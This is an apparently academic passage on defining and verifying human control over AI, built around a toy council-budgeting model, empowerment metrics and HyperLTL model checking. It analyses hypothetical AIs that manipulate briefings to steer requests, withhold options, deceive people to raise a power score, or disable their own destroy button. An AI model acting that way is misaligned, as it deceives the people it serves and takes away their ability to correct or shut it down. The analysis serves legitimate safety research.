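Fischer (1999) later described the case differently, saying in *Responsibility and Self Expression* that an agent in Jones's position has *guidance control* but not *regulative control*. Regulative control requires access to alternatives. Guidance control depends on the process that actually led to the action, and Fischer holds that it is the kind of control responsibility requires.

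The usual example is a car with dual controls. A learner steers the car to the right. Her instructor is happy with this, but would have used his own controls to make it go right if she had tried to go anywhere else. She guides the car, although she can't make it go another way. She would not be guiding it if her steering wheel did nothing and the car happened to turn right on its own.

Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998, give a first approximation of guidance control. The action must come from the agent's own mechanism, meaning the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. That mechanism must also be at least weakly responsive to reasons, which means that *some* possible reason would lead the agent to act differently.

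Weak responsiveness is too easy to achieve. An AI would be weakly responsive even if it adopted budget B only when the council asked for it unanimously on 29 February. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require *moderate* responsiveness, meaning that the agent recognises reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern and acts on at least some of them.

### Did the council's request produce the budget?

Suppose the council's competence is 0, it has the Fixed AI, and it asks for A every year. From the outside this looks like a Frankfurt case, because the council wants A and gets A, nobody overrules it, and it could not have got anything else.

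However, the council's request had no effect on the budget. The Fixed AI adopts A whatever the council asks for, so the rule that makes B impossible also produces A. If we remove that rule, as Frankfurt's test requires, nothing is left to write the budget. The council is in the same position as the learner whose wheel does nothing. It is also less like the Jones with Black in the background than the Jones who panicked, because that Jones had earlier decided to do the same thing, but his decision played no part in his doing it.

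A different machine, the *Override AI*, is more like Black. It drafts whichever budget the council asks for, then replaces any draft that isn't A. When the council asks for A, the AI drafts A because the council asked for it, and the override does nothing. Without the override, the council would still have got A for the same reason.

| AI | How it sets a delegated budget | Does the budget depend on the request? | Would it depend on the request with no override? |
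|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | Drafts what the council asks for and adopts it | Yes | Yes |
| Override | Drafts what the council asks for, then replaces any draft that isn't A | No | Yes |
| Fixed | Drafts A whatever the council asks for | No | No |

The Override and Fixed AIs have the same traces over the four variables of the council model, so no state predicate or hyperproperty over those variables can distinguish them. If guidance control matters, the model is therefore too coarse. Adding a variable d for the draft is enough to distinguish them, because d depends on the council's request with the Override AI but not with the Fixed AI.

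With the Override AI, the council can still ask for B, an alternative that Jones lacks in Frankfurt's example. A *Watchful AI* removes this alternative. It follows instructions, but it also listens to the members' debate, and if they begin to lean towards B, it rewrites their briefing so that they ask for A. If they never lean towards B, it behaves exactly like the Follower. But the model with the Watchful AI has no trace on which the council asks for B, and so none on which the draft is B.

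When the council asks for A of its own accord, a defender of guidance control can say that the council controls the budget as much with the Override and Watchful AIs as with the Follower. The defender can't say the same about the Fixed AI.

### The master who never interferes

In political philosophy, Philip Pettit and other civic republicans give much more weight to what could have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out one of their standard examples, a well-meaning slave master. The law lets him treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, his slaves are fairly free, and a slave even becomes freer as he gets better at reading the master's moods and staying on his good side.

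Republicans reject both conclusions. On Pettit's account, people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The master has this capacity whether or not he uses it. Pettit calls this freedom *non-domination*.

Black has the same capacity. He can impose his will on Jones whenever he likes, and he holds back only because Jones happens to want the same thing. Jones may therefore be both responsible for his action and dominated. Frankfurt and Pettit don't contradict each other, because Frankfurt is concerned with whom to blame for an action and Pettit with who has power over whom. Research on loss of control is closer to Pettit's concern, because it aims to establish what people could do if they and an AI disagreed. A record of agreement is poor evidence about that.

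Domination also depends on whether the AI could have chosen differently, which the formulas for influence can miss. Suppose a *Kindly AI* can adopt any budget it likes but has always chosen to do as the council asks. If the council had asked for a different budget, it would have got that one, so the council has influence on this trace. But a world model that lists "refuse" among the AI's options each year also contains traces on which the AI refuses, so o = u is not an invariant and the council has no strategy that guarantees it budget B. Checking an ordinary invariant is therefore enough to expose the problem, provided that the verifier doesn't assume the AI's goodwill.

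Republicans don't count every power to interfere as domination. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her, but he doesn't dominate her, because she controls the arrangement. A council could similarly tell its AI to delay any request for B by a month, in case the members change their minds.

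Republican theorists disagree about what makes power "arbitrary". On a democratic account, power is arbitrary unless the people it affects control it. On a procedural account, power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. An override that always follows a published rule might pass the procedural test even if the council had no say in the rule and can't repeal it. The democratic account seems the better guide to loss of control, since a perfectly predictable AI can still leave people with no say.

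### How far the alternatives should reach

Christian List and Laura Valentini avoid the dispute about arbitrariness by dropping that condition. According to Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, they define freedom as the robust absence of constraints, whether arbitrary or not, and call it *freedom as independence*. "Robust" means that the constraints are absent from a range of nearby possible worlds as well as from the actual one. On this view, the override counts as a constraint on what the council can do, whoever controls it and however well known its rule is.

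Carter and Shnayderman object that nobody could ever be free in this sense. Suppose Mark wants to take a nap. His wife could easily stab him as he falls asleep. She almost certainly won't, but List and Valentini care about whether interference occurs in a nearby possible world, not how probable it is. The world in which she stabs him is nearby because it differs from ours in little more than her decision. So if a slave with a kindly master is unfree because the master could interfere at any moment, Mark is also unfree to take a nap.

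Carter and Shnayderman argue that treating freedom as a matter of degree doesn't help, because Mark's protection would be no more robust than the slave's. They prefer the liberal approach, which weighs each possible interference by how likely it would be if the person tried to act. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) also concludes that freedom as independence is impossible, because it is meant to avoid a trade-off that no conception of freedom can avoid.

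A verifier faces a similar problem. If her world model includes every conceivable event, such as a saboteur entering the server room, no AI will pass. If she relies on probabilities instead, she can certify a Kindly AI that is very unlikely to refuse. Republican political theorists would object that a reliably kind master still has power over others, and that the remedy is to reduce that power rather than improve his character.

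A specification for an AI can avoid part of this difficulty because it doesn't have to be a general theory of freedom. It can cover every choice the AI could make, while assigning probabilities to power cuts and to the actions of clerks and saboteurs. The council is then secure against the AI if the council can get budget B whatever the AI chooses, for example because a clerk who answers to the council must sign every budget. Whether the clerk is trustworthy is a separate question, and there may be ordinary evidence about it.

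### Tracking and tracing

Guidance control has already entered the debate about autonomous machines. Campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control" over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, often without explaining in detail what the phrase means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it in detail by extending Fischer and Ravizza's theory. The paper treats the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

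The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It labelled every new picture correctly, but only because the wolves in the pictures stood in snow and the huskies didn't. Its fault concerned only pictures it never saw, such as a husky in snow, which it would have called a wolf.

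To state tracking for the council, let m be the budget that the council has good reason to want. The state predicate o = m is true in any year when the council has reason to want A and gets it, even with the Fixed AI. Requiring o = m as an invariant comes much closer to tracking, because the verifier also checks the traces on which m is B. But if the model contains no such traces, the Fixed AI satisfies the invariant too. Tracking therefore requires both the right response in each case and cases in which the reasons differ.

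Designers can make tracking easier by narrowing the range of situations the system will face. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes to keep self-driving cars away from pedestrians and cyclists they can't cope with safely. This is sensible for traffic, but the same method can conceal a loss of control. An AI that never mentions budget B in its briefings to the council also narrows the range of requests it will have to meet, but it does so by keeping reasons from the council.

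The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose they must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon can be under meaningful human control while it carries out a commander's unlawful attack. Similarly, the Fixed AI might track the reasons of a national legislature that wants every city to have budget A, and that would have had the AI programmed for B if its reasons had favoured B. The legislature, not the council, would then have meaningful control of the city's budget.

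The second condition, *tracing*, is backward-looking. It requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the army's responsibility, while its commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition fails because no individual meets both requirements.

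Tracing bases responsibility for an outcome on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. Similarly, if the members of a council at c = 0 understood the AI when they gave up budgeting ten years ago, they might be answerable for today's budget, even though today's council cannot change it.

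Tracking concerns how the system would respond to other reasons, and tracing concerns how the actual trace came about, much as Nozick's historical principles concern how property came to be held. Neither condition is therefore a predicate of the present state as the council model describes it. A history variable that records who understood what when the council delegated could capture most of tracing, but "in a position to understand" describes an ability that the person may never have used.

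### What a defender of guidance control still needs

Suppose someone claims that a council with the Override AI controls its budget whenever it asks for A, even though the budget could not have been B. Their argument needs three premises.

1. **The council's request actually produced the budget.** A new state variable could record whether the draft or the override determined this year's outcome. The premise would then be a state predicate, as long as the record is accurate. But the Fixed AI also produces a draft, and the council is behind a draft only if the AI wrote it in response to the request. This leads to the second premise.
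2. **The process responds to the council's reasons.** This is a claim about what the process would do if the council had reason to want something else. Fischer and Ravizza, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report, deny that the agent must be able to bring those other cases about. The cases serve only to show that the actual mechanism has "some actually operative dispositional feature". A glass can be fragile, after all, even if nobody ever drops it. But to call the glass fragile is still to say something about what would happen if somebody did.
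3. **The process is the council's own.** For Fischer and Ravizza, this means that the agent has taken responsibility for the mechanism, which excludes brainwashing and similar manipulation. It therefore depends partly on the past. It may also be too weak. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) offers a counterexample to their theory in which someone acts through a process that responds to reasons and for which she has taken responsibility.

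The second premise is the important one for verification. A defender of state predicates can store the disposition in a variable, "responsive", just as she can add a variable that names the AI. But checking whether the variable is true still requires working out how the process would treat requests the council never made.

The verifier therefore still has to compare cases when she checks guidance control, but they are different cases. To check influence, she changes the council's request and leaves the rest of the system in place, including any override. To check guidance control, she first disables anything that would intervene and then changes the request. With the Override AI, she can get the same information from the system's own traces by comparing drafts instead of budgets. With the Watchful AI, she has to examine a modified system because the council doesn't ask for B on any trace,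 much as the test for actual causation does in cases of preemption.

The two comparisons give the same result for the Follower and the Fixed AI, and differ only when something is ready to intervene. A council with the Override AI could have guidance control of its budget for fifty years and discover the override only in the first year the council wants B.

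## Measures that assign human power to a single state

Control can be defined on states by assigning each state a number that measures how much people could achieve from it. This is better than adding a variable for each new counterexample. A verifier can calculate the number for every state from information already in the world model. People then count as being in control if the current state's number is high enough, and any comparison between traces happens inside the calculation.

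### Empowerment

The best-known number of this kind is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Polani, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. The idea comes from the theory of communication. A person "sends" an action, the world "delivers" a later state, and the capacity is the largest amount of information that can get through:

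E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action taken in state s, and S′ is the later state. I is their *mutual information*, the average number of bits that S′ reveals about A. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose her actions, including at random.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why the maximum matters. Suppose 99 of a person's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. If she picks an action uniformly at random, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. If she picks the last action half the time, it is 1 bit, which better reflects her ability to choose between two outcomes. The maximum also matters for a council that always asks for budget A. The council's actual requests carry no information, even with the Follower AI, but its empowerment depends on what it could have asked for.

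At c = 0 with the Follower, the council's next instruction determines the next budget, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Its empowerment is also 1 bit with the Fixed AI, even though the council can't influence the budget, because the council still determines the instruction u, which is part of the next state. To get the expected 0 bits, the modeller has to measure influence on the budget alone. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows for this with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the state the agent wants to control.

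Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give a more extreme example. A person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps in which to act. A robot can give her one of two things:

- **A board with seven switches.** At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories and her empowerment is 9 bits. She can't enter any of the rooms.
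- **Access to the rooms.** She can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay where she is. That makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits.

A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches.

Empowerment also depends on whose model of the world we use. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective* empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from *subjective* empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. A council that wrongly thinks the Fixed AI obeys it has 1 bit of subjective empowerment over the budget but 0 bits of objective empowerment.

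### Counting the goals a person can reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoids the problem of useless switches by starting from goals. It calculates a person's power in a state s in four steps.

1. **List possible goals.** A goal g is a set of states, such as all the states next year in which the budget is A. No state in the set may be reachable from another, so a trace can't reach the same goal twice. The AI doesn't try to guess which goal the person really has. It uses a wide range of goals, chosen so that every trace reaches at least one.
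2. **Find the probability of reaching each goal.** V(s, g) is the probability that the person would reach g from s if she were pursuing it. A computer finds it by *backward induction*, starting from the end of the period and working back. The value of each state is an average over the states s′ that could come next, counting 1 if s′ is in g and adding γV(s′, g) for the chance of reaching g later. The discount γ is slightly below 1 and doesn't affect goals that are one step away.
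3. **Allow for human limitations.** The person sometimes acts out of habit. Otherwise she chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. This is *bounded rationality*, and it lowers V below what a perfect planner could achieve.
4. **Combine the goals.** Her power is W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ, where the sum is over all the goals and ζ is greater than 1.

If she can choose among k goals and reach any of them with certainty, W is log₂ k. Two certain options give log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Suppose instead that she can only choose which of two coins to toss. One coin leads to outcome 1 or 2 and the other to outcome 3 or 4, so she can reach each of the four outcomes with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2, her power is log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, it would be 1 bit, the same as for two certain options. An exponent above 1 therefore captures the idea, also found in Chin and colleagues'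 definition of control, that people must be able to get what they want *reliably*.

The council at c = 0 has two natural goals, "next year's budget is A" and "next year's budget is B". The table uses ζ = 2 and assumes that revenue is high half the time and that the council knows how its AI behaves.

| AI | V for A | V for B | W in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follower, but the council gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
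| Fair-weather: obeys if revenue is high, otherwise adopts A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Fixed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys if revenue is high, otherwise does the opposite | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

This is an advantage over the formulas for influence. "No influence" and "influence from every trace" are both false for the Fair-weather AI, but its W score is between those of the Fixed AI and the Follower. The AI that does the opposite when revenue is low satisfies "influence from every trace", but it has the lowest W score in the table because the council can't use that influence to get what it wants.

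W depends on the AI's predictability as well as the council's control. The council has no influence over the budget with either the Fixed AI or the coin-tossing AI, yet their scores differ by one bit because the Fixed AI is predictable. If the goals don't overlap, however, a positive W proves that the council has some influence. If the council's behaviour made no difference, the probabilities of the goals would add up to at most 1, and so would their squares, so W couldn't be above 0.

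If the goals overlap, even that can fail. With the Fixed AI, the goals "next year's budget is A" and "the city has a budget next year" are both certain to be met, and this certainty alone makes W 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham suggest non-overlapping goals as a natural choice but do not require them.

### One state with two scores

The state (0, delegate, A, A) can occur with either AI, but W assigns it 1 bit with the Follower and 0 bits with the Fixed AI. W therefore depends on more than the four variables in the state. It is a function of the state only when the model's transitions, the AI's policy, the list of goals and the account of how people behave are fixed.

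An auditor can read c, the council's competence, directly from the state, but she has to compute W because it also depends on what can happen from that state. A verifier could compute W once for every state, as she can for the locked states, and then treat "W is at least 1" as an ordinary safe region. If the city replaces its AI, she has to compute these values again, even if no variable has changed.

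W depends just as much on the list of goals. If the two goals are "the council sets next year's budget" and "the AI sets next year's budget", W is 0 bits in the four locked states and 1 bit in the other ten. At c = 0 with the Follower, the council has 1 bit of power over which budget the city gets but 0 bits over who sets it.

Heitzig and Potham also put part of the past into the state. In their 2025 model, people expect the AI to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out by a binding commitment. If the Follower has made no commitment, asking for A and asking for B look equally useless, so the modelled council chooses at random. Each goal is then achieved with probability 1/2 and the score is −1 bit, which is lower than with the Fixed AI. They chose this assumption to give AIs a reason to make commitments, and acknowledge that it is not realistic. The assumption requires the model to record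 what the AI has promised, so they treat different commitment histories as different states, which in effect adds a history variable.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) drops the worst-case assumption and lets people learn from how the AI has behaved. The Kindly AI could refuse any request but never does, so a council with long experience of it might score almost 1 bit without any promise from the AI, even though the council would still depend on the AI's goodwill.

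### Measuring change against a baseline

Two other approaches measure how much an AI has changed what is possible. *Relative reachability*, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an AI for making states harder to reach than they would be in a baseline. *Attainable utility preservation*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises changes in how well the AI could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Both are defined from the AI's perspective, as Heitzig and Potham point out, and do not directly measure what people can do.

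The number of states counted as lost then depends on the baseline. Suppose the council has delegated for three years and has c = 0 in year 4. It can then reach only two states, compared with 14 at the start. If the AI had declined the work, the council would have done it and kept its skills, unless all its accountants were going to retire after year 3 anyway. The table shows how many of the 14 states count as lost at the end of year 4, using the simplest version of relative reachability.

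| Baseline | Nobody was going to retire | The accountants were going to retire |
|---|---|---|
| The situation at the start | 12 | 12 |
| What would have happened if the AI had never done the work | 12 | 0 |
| What would have happened if the AI had declined in year 4 only | 0 | 0 |

Under the first baseline, the AI counts as responsible for retirements it didn't cause, which would give it a reason to stop people retiring. The second correctly separates the AI's effects from everything else. The third shows a loss in year 3 if nobody was going to retire, but from year 4 the council's inability to write budgets counts as normal. In all six cases the council has lost the ability to write a budget. Baselines are therefore useful for deciding what an AI is responsible for, but not whether people are in control.

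Attainable utility preservation detects a gain in the AI's power that the count of states leaves out. While the council can still write budgets, an AI that wanted budget A couldn't be sure of getting it, but once c = 0, it could. If the baseline is an AI that declined the work, the measure penalizes this gain.

Reachability can also stay the same while people lose influence. If the AI tosses a coin each year to choose between budgets A and B, both remain reachable, but the council no longer has any say in which one it gets. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and measures changes in a person's influence instead. The paper simulates grids in which an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander pursues their own goals. The bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant in 27–96% of the randomly generated grids, depending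 on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same layouts.

The baseline can also be a reference assistant. The Fixed AI reduces the council's influence over the budget by 1 bit compared with the Follower, but by nothing compared with an assistant that acts at random. Yang and colleagues also use the mutual information produced by people's actual behaviour, without taking the maximum. On this measure, a council that always asks for A has no influence to lose with any AI.

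### A robot that maximises human power

Heitzig and Potham also propose that AI systems pursue W, combined across people and over time, as an objective. They tested this in a small simulated grid with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door that the human couldn't open. The robot didn't know which square the human wanted to reach, and its objective treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

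The result shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without any information about what the human wants. But the experiment used a single layout, and helping the human never conflicted with keeping the robot running. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach, and for tests with real people.

The paper's theoretical analysis covers harder cases and identifies several side effects. The robot might manipulate people's beliefs about one another, acquire more power than the people it helps, shift power from some people to others, or refuse to be paused or destroyed.

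The last of these would count as loss of control on most definitions. In their example, a person can reach about 100 goals with the robot's help, and the robot decides whether its pause and destroy buttons work. Even if she would press "destroy" with only 0.1% probability at each step, the robot enables that button only if she could still reach about 92 goals without its help. It usually leaves the pause button working. The option to destroy the robot counts as one more goal, so losing it reduces her power by only about 0.01 bits, whereas losing the robot's help could put many goals out of her reach.

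Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether the side effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. This reasoning holds only if the metric captures human power, which is the point in question. In their 2026 paper, they expect the metric to miss some important aspects of power, which is one reason they recommend maximising it only softly.

A verifier can use W without asking any AI to maximise it, for example by requiring a minimum score in every reachable state. But losing the destroy button would hardly lower a score computed over 100 goals. She would do better to give shutdown its own pair of goals, "the AI is running" and "the AI is off", and require 1 bit of power over that pair.

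### Whose power, and in whose model?

So far the council has counted as one person. Suppose instead that it has seven members and the AI is committed to following the majority. A member who wants budget B gets it if at least three of the other six vote for it. If those six are equally likely to vote either way, the probability of this is 42/64, or about 0.66. The same is true of A, so each member's power is log₂(2 × 0.66²), or about −0.2 bits, even though the seven members together control the budget completely. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could define power for groups as well as individuals, but they don't develop this.

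The setting recommended in the 2025 paper combines individual scores by adding up 1/2^W for everyone, with a lower total counting as better. This strongly protects people with little power. If everyone starts with at least two options, no gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options, but gains to two others can. For example, if three people have two options each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. If one of them loses her choice and the others get eight options each, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. A verifier who finds this unacceptable can set a minimum for each person instead of combining their scores.

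A score also leaves out how people came to have it. A council that voted to delegate and one that gradually came to delegate without a vote get the same W if they end up in the same state with the same AI. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that goals about whole paths, such as eating an apple after finishing a coffee, become sets of states once each state records its history. The metric could then cover a goal such as "we delegate only after a vote", but W would measure whether the council *could* delegate in that way, not whether it did.

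Deception can even raise the score. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who would normally settle into a pattern where one always reaches her goal and the other reaches hers a third of the time. If the robot falsely convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both decide to cooperate and each reaches her goal three-quarters of the time, an outcome that scores higher under the robot's objective.

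Finally, V depends on what people *would* do if they had a given goal, which nobody can read from the state. Some models of human behaviour give more than one answer. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which a person repeatedly chooses between staying in a good situation and leaving it forever. How much she gains by staying depends on how well she will choose later, which in turn depends on how much she gains by staying. At one level of rationality, their equations have three solutions, in which she stays with probability 0.52, 0.59 or 0.72. The problem can't arise in a model that never returns to an earlier state, and the 2026 version assumes such a model.

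A unique answer can still be wrong if the model of human behaviour is wrong. The council whose AI-written briefings never mention budget B is an example. If the modeller assumes that a council with good reason to want B would ask for it, W is 1 bit. If she assumes that it would ask for B only one time in ten, because its members have barely heard of it, W is log₂(1² + 0.1²), or about 0.01 bits. The AI is the Follower in both models, and the council asks for A and gets it every year.

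## What verification costs in finite models

A computer can check invariants, temporal formulas and HyperLTL formulas against any model with finitely many states, a task called *model checking*. The time this takes depends on the model's size and the kind of specification. Some specifications take little more time to check than an invariant, while others take so long that a verifier may have to check a weaker one instead.

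Models grow quickly as people add variables. The council model has only 14 states, but 40 true-or-false variables have 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 10¹². A program that examined a billion per second would take about 18 minutes to go through them all.

### Invariants, temporal formulas and ways back

To check an invariant, the verifier lists the states in which the model can start, adds every state that can follow a listed one, and repeats until no new states appear. She then tests the predicate in each listed state. In the council model, she examines 14 states and 48 transitions once each. In general, the time this takes is proportional to the size of the model.

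The usual way to check a formula of linear temporal logic is to look for a trace that violates it. A program builds an automaton that accepts exactly the violating traces, runs it alongside the model, and searches for a combined run that the automaton accepts. For example, a trace violates □◇(mode = self) if every year from some point on is delegated, as when the state (0, delegate, A, A) repeats forever. The time this takes is again proportional to the size of the model, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

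The exponential growth comes from the past events the automaton has to track. Suppose a city has ten departments and requires that at least one of them never delegates its work to an AI. A violation is a trace on which all ten delegate at some point, so the automaton has to record which departments have already done so. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and twenty departments would give about a million. Specifications are usually short compared with models, so engineers can often tolerate this growth.

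The verifier checks AG EF p, the formula for a permanent way back, with the same backward search that found the council's locked states. This takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. The same bound holds if the council needs a strategy that leads to p whatever an AI company does. A specification against lock-in therefore need not take longer to check than an ordinary trace property, even though no trace property is equivalent to it.

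AG EF p switches from "on every trace" to "on some trace", but the way back only has to begin in the current state, so verification doesn't require tracking how the council got there. Influence is harder to verify because the alternative trace has to match the original year by year in everything except the council's instructions and their effects.

### Running two copies side by side

Suppose a verifier wants to show that the Fixed AI ignores the council in delegated years. The claim is that any two traces with the same competence and the same decisions about delegation so far also have the same budget whenever the year is delegated. As a formula, this begins with two "for all" quantifiers and has no alternation, so she can use self-composition:

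1. Make two copies of the model, each with its own c, mode, u and o. A state of the combined system is a pair of council states, so there are 14 × 14 = 196 of them.
2. Discard the pairs in which competence or mode differs, because the claim doesn't cover traces that have diverged in this way. This leaves 28 pairs.
3. Check that the two budgets are the same in every remaining pair with a delegated year.

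The check succeeds with the Fixed AI but fails in the first year with the Follower, because (3, delegate, A, A) and (3, delegate, B, B) have different budgets. That pair also proves that the council has some influence.

With 40 true-or-false variables, two copies have about 10²⁴ pairs of states. Checking a billion pairs per second would take 38 million years, compared with 18 minutes for the states of a single copy at the same rate. Practical tools avoid this by describing whole sets of states with formulas instead of listing each state. For these tools, a second copy only doubles the number of variables, from 40 to 80.

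MCHyper, a 2015 tool for digital circuits, joins several copies of a circuit to a small monitoring circuit and passes the result to an existing hardware verifier. According to *AutoHyper* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023), MCHyper can handle circuits with thousands of latches, each storing one bit. That was a large advance on the first HyperLTL prototype, which Clarkson and colleagues themselves had called "impractical for real-world programs".

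Some specifications need too many copies for even this approach to work well. In *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah (2019) study limits on how much one party can influence what another sees. The standard method shows that the influence is at most b bits by checking that, among any 2ᵇ + 1 traces, at least two have the same output. This takes three copies of the system for 1 bit and 1,025 for 10 bits. Their method instead counts the distinguishable traces, and its memory use grows only with the logarithm of the limit.

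For control, people would want a minimum rather than a maximum, such as "from every trace, at least n different series of budgets were possible". The counting method also covers this. But the HyperLTL formula needs one "for all" followed by n "there is" quantifiers, which is an alternation.

### When every trace needs an alternative

Influence from every trace also needs a quantifier alternation, because its formula begins ∀π ∃π′. The verifier has to show that each trace has a suitable partner, which may differ from trace to trace, so searching for a bad pair of traces is not enough.

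Finkbeiner describes the basic algorithm for such formulas, which uses automata that accept or reject infinite traces. One example is the council at c = 0 with the Fair-weather AI, which does what the council asks when revenue is high and adopts A when revenue is low.

1. Build an automaton that reads two traces at once and accepts them if they have the same revenue in every year and different budgets in at least one.
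2. Combine it with the model, so that the second trace has to be one the model allows, and then hide the second trace. The new automaton reads a single trace and accepts it if a suitable alternative exists. Here, it accepts the traces on which revenue is high at least once.
3. *Complement* this automaton by building another that accepts exactly the traces it rejects. Here, these are the traces on which revenue is always low.
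4. Combine the complement with the model and look for a trace that it accepts. If there is one, the formula is false.

Revenue can stay low forever, so the formula is false for the Fair-weather AI. For the Follower, the automaton in step 2 accepts every trace of the model, so step 4 finds nothing and the formula is true.

Complementation takes the most computation. The automaton from step 2 accepts a trace if at least one guess at the alternative succeeds. Its complement has to check that *every* guess fails, so it tracks all of them at once. An automaton with n positions has 2ⁿ sets of positions, and a complement for infinite traces can be larger still. If n is 10¹², then 2ⁿ has about 300 billion digits. A program can explore the complement without writing it all down, but it may still need exponential time in the worst case.

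This puts anyone who wants to certify human control at a disadvantage. By comparing pairs of traces, a verifier can prove that people have no influence, and a pair that refutes this claim proves that they have some influence somewhere. Neither proof needs complementation. But to certify safety, she would have to prove that people's influence survives on every trace, which requires a quantifier alternation. Proving some influence somewhere is not enough, because even the Fair-weather AI satisfies that condition.

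### What each further alternation adds

Finkbeiner's survey gives the computational complexity of checking a fixed HyperLTL formula as the model grows, where the model's size is its number of states and transitions, not its number of variables.

| Alternations in the formula | Any finite model | Model without loops | Tree-shaped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | NL | NL | L |
| One | PSPACE | NP or coNP | L |
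| Two | EXPSPACE | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | L |
| Each one after that | One more exponential | One level higher | L |

In plain words:

- **L and NL** mean that the computer only needs enough memory to keep its place in the model a fixed number of times. NL also allows it to guess which way to go next. Problems in both classes take at most polynomial time, and finding out whether one state can reach another is a typical NL problem. A comparison without alternation is therefore in the same class as an invariant, although the extra copies still make it slower.
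- **NP and coNP** mean that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution (NP) or a proposed counterexample (coNP), but may take very long to find one. The polynomial hierarchy stacks such searches inside one another.
- **PSPACE** means that the memory needed is polynomial in the size of the model. The best known methods for the hardest problems in this class take exponential time.
- **EXPSPACE** means that even the memory can be exponential in the size of the model.

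Each entry is also a lower bound, because the problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. A better algorithm may do well on many models, but none can improve on the worst-case bound unless some of these classes turn out to be the same.

A formula about the *best* available alternative has two quantifier alternations. For example, a council might want a guarantee that every trace has an alternative with the same revenue on which the council gets budget B at least as early as on any other trace with that revenue. The formula for this guarantee begins ∀π ∃π′ ∀π″.

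Models without loops are much easier to verify. Adding the year to the state and stopping after a fixed period removes the loops. A ten-year version of the council model has at most 140 states, and checking a formula with one alternation is then in NP or coNP instead of PSPACE. The result only covers those ten years.

Checking a tree takes little computation for its size, but this is of limited use because turning a model into a tree can make it much larger. In a tree, no two histories lead to the same state, so the ten-year council model would need a separate final state for each of its 561,152 runs.

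All these figures are for formulas that compare traces year by year. Suppose a request for B adds a year of paperwork, after which everything happens as before but a year later. The two traces then have different revenue in most years, so under the formula they may not count as alternatives to each other. *Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL* (Bozzelli, Peron and Sánchez, 2021) defines two extensions of HyperLTL in which traces can move at different speeds. Model checking is *undecidable* for both, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. For the extension that skips steps in which nothing relevant changes, model checking is undecidable even without alternation. But the paper also gives a restricted version of that extension that is no harder to model check than HyperLTL.

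### What the tools can do

Beutner and Finkbeiner's AutoHyper was the first complete tool for HyperLTL formulas with any number of alternations. "Complete" means that, with enough time and memory, it always determines whether the model satisfies the formula. It follows the automata-based algorithm, except that for the outermost alternation it uses a separate program to check whether the automaton from step 2 accepts every trace of the model. Such programs can often do this without constructing the whole complement.

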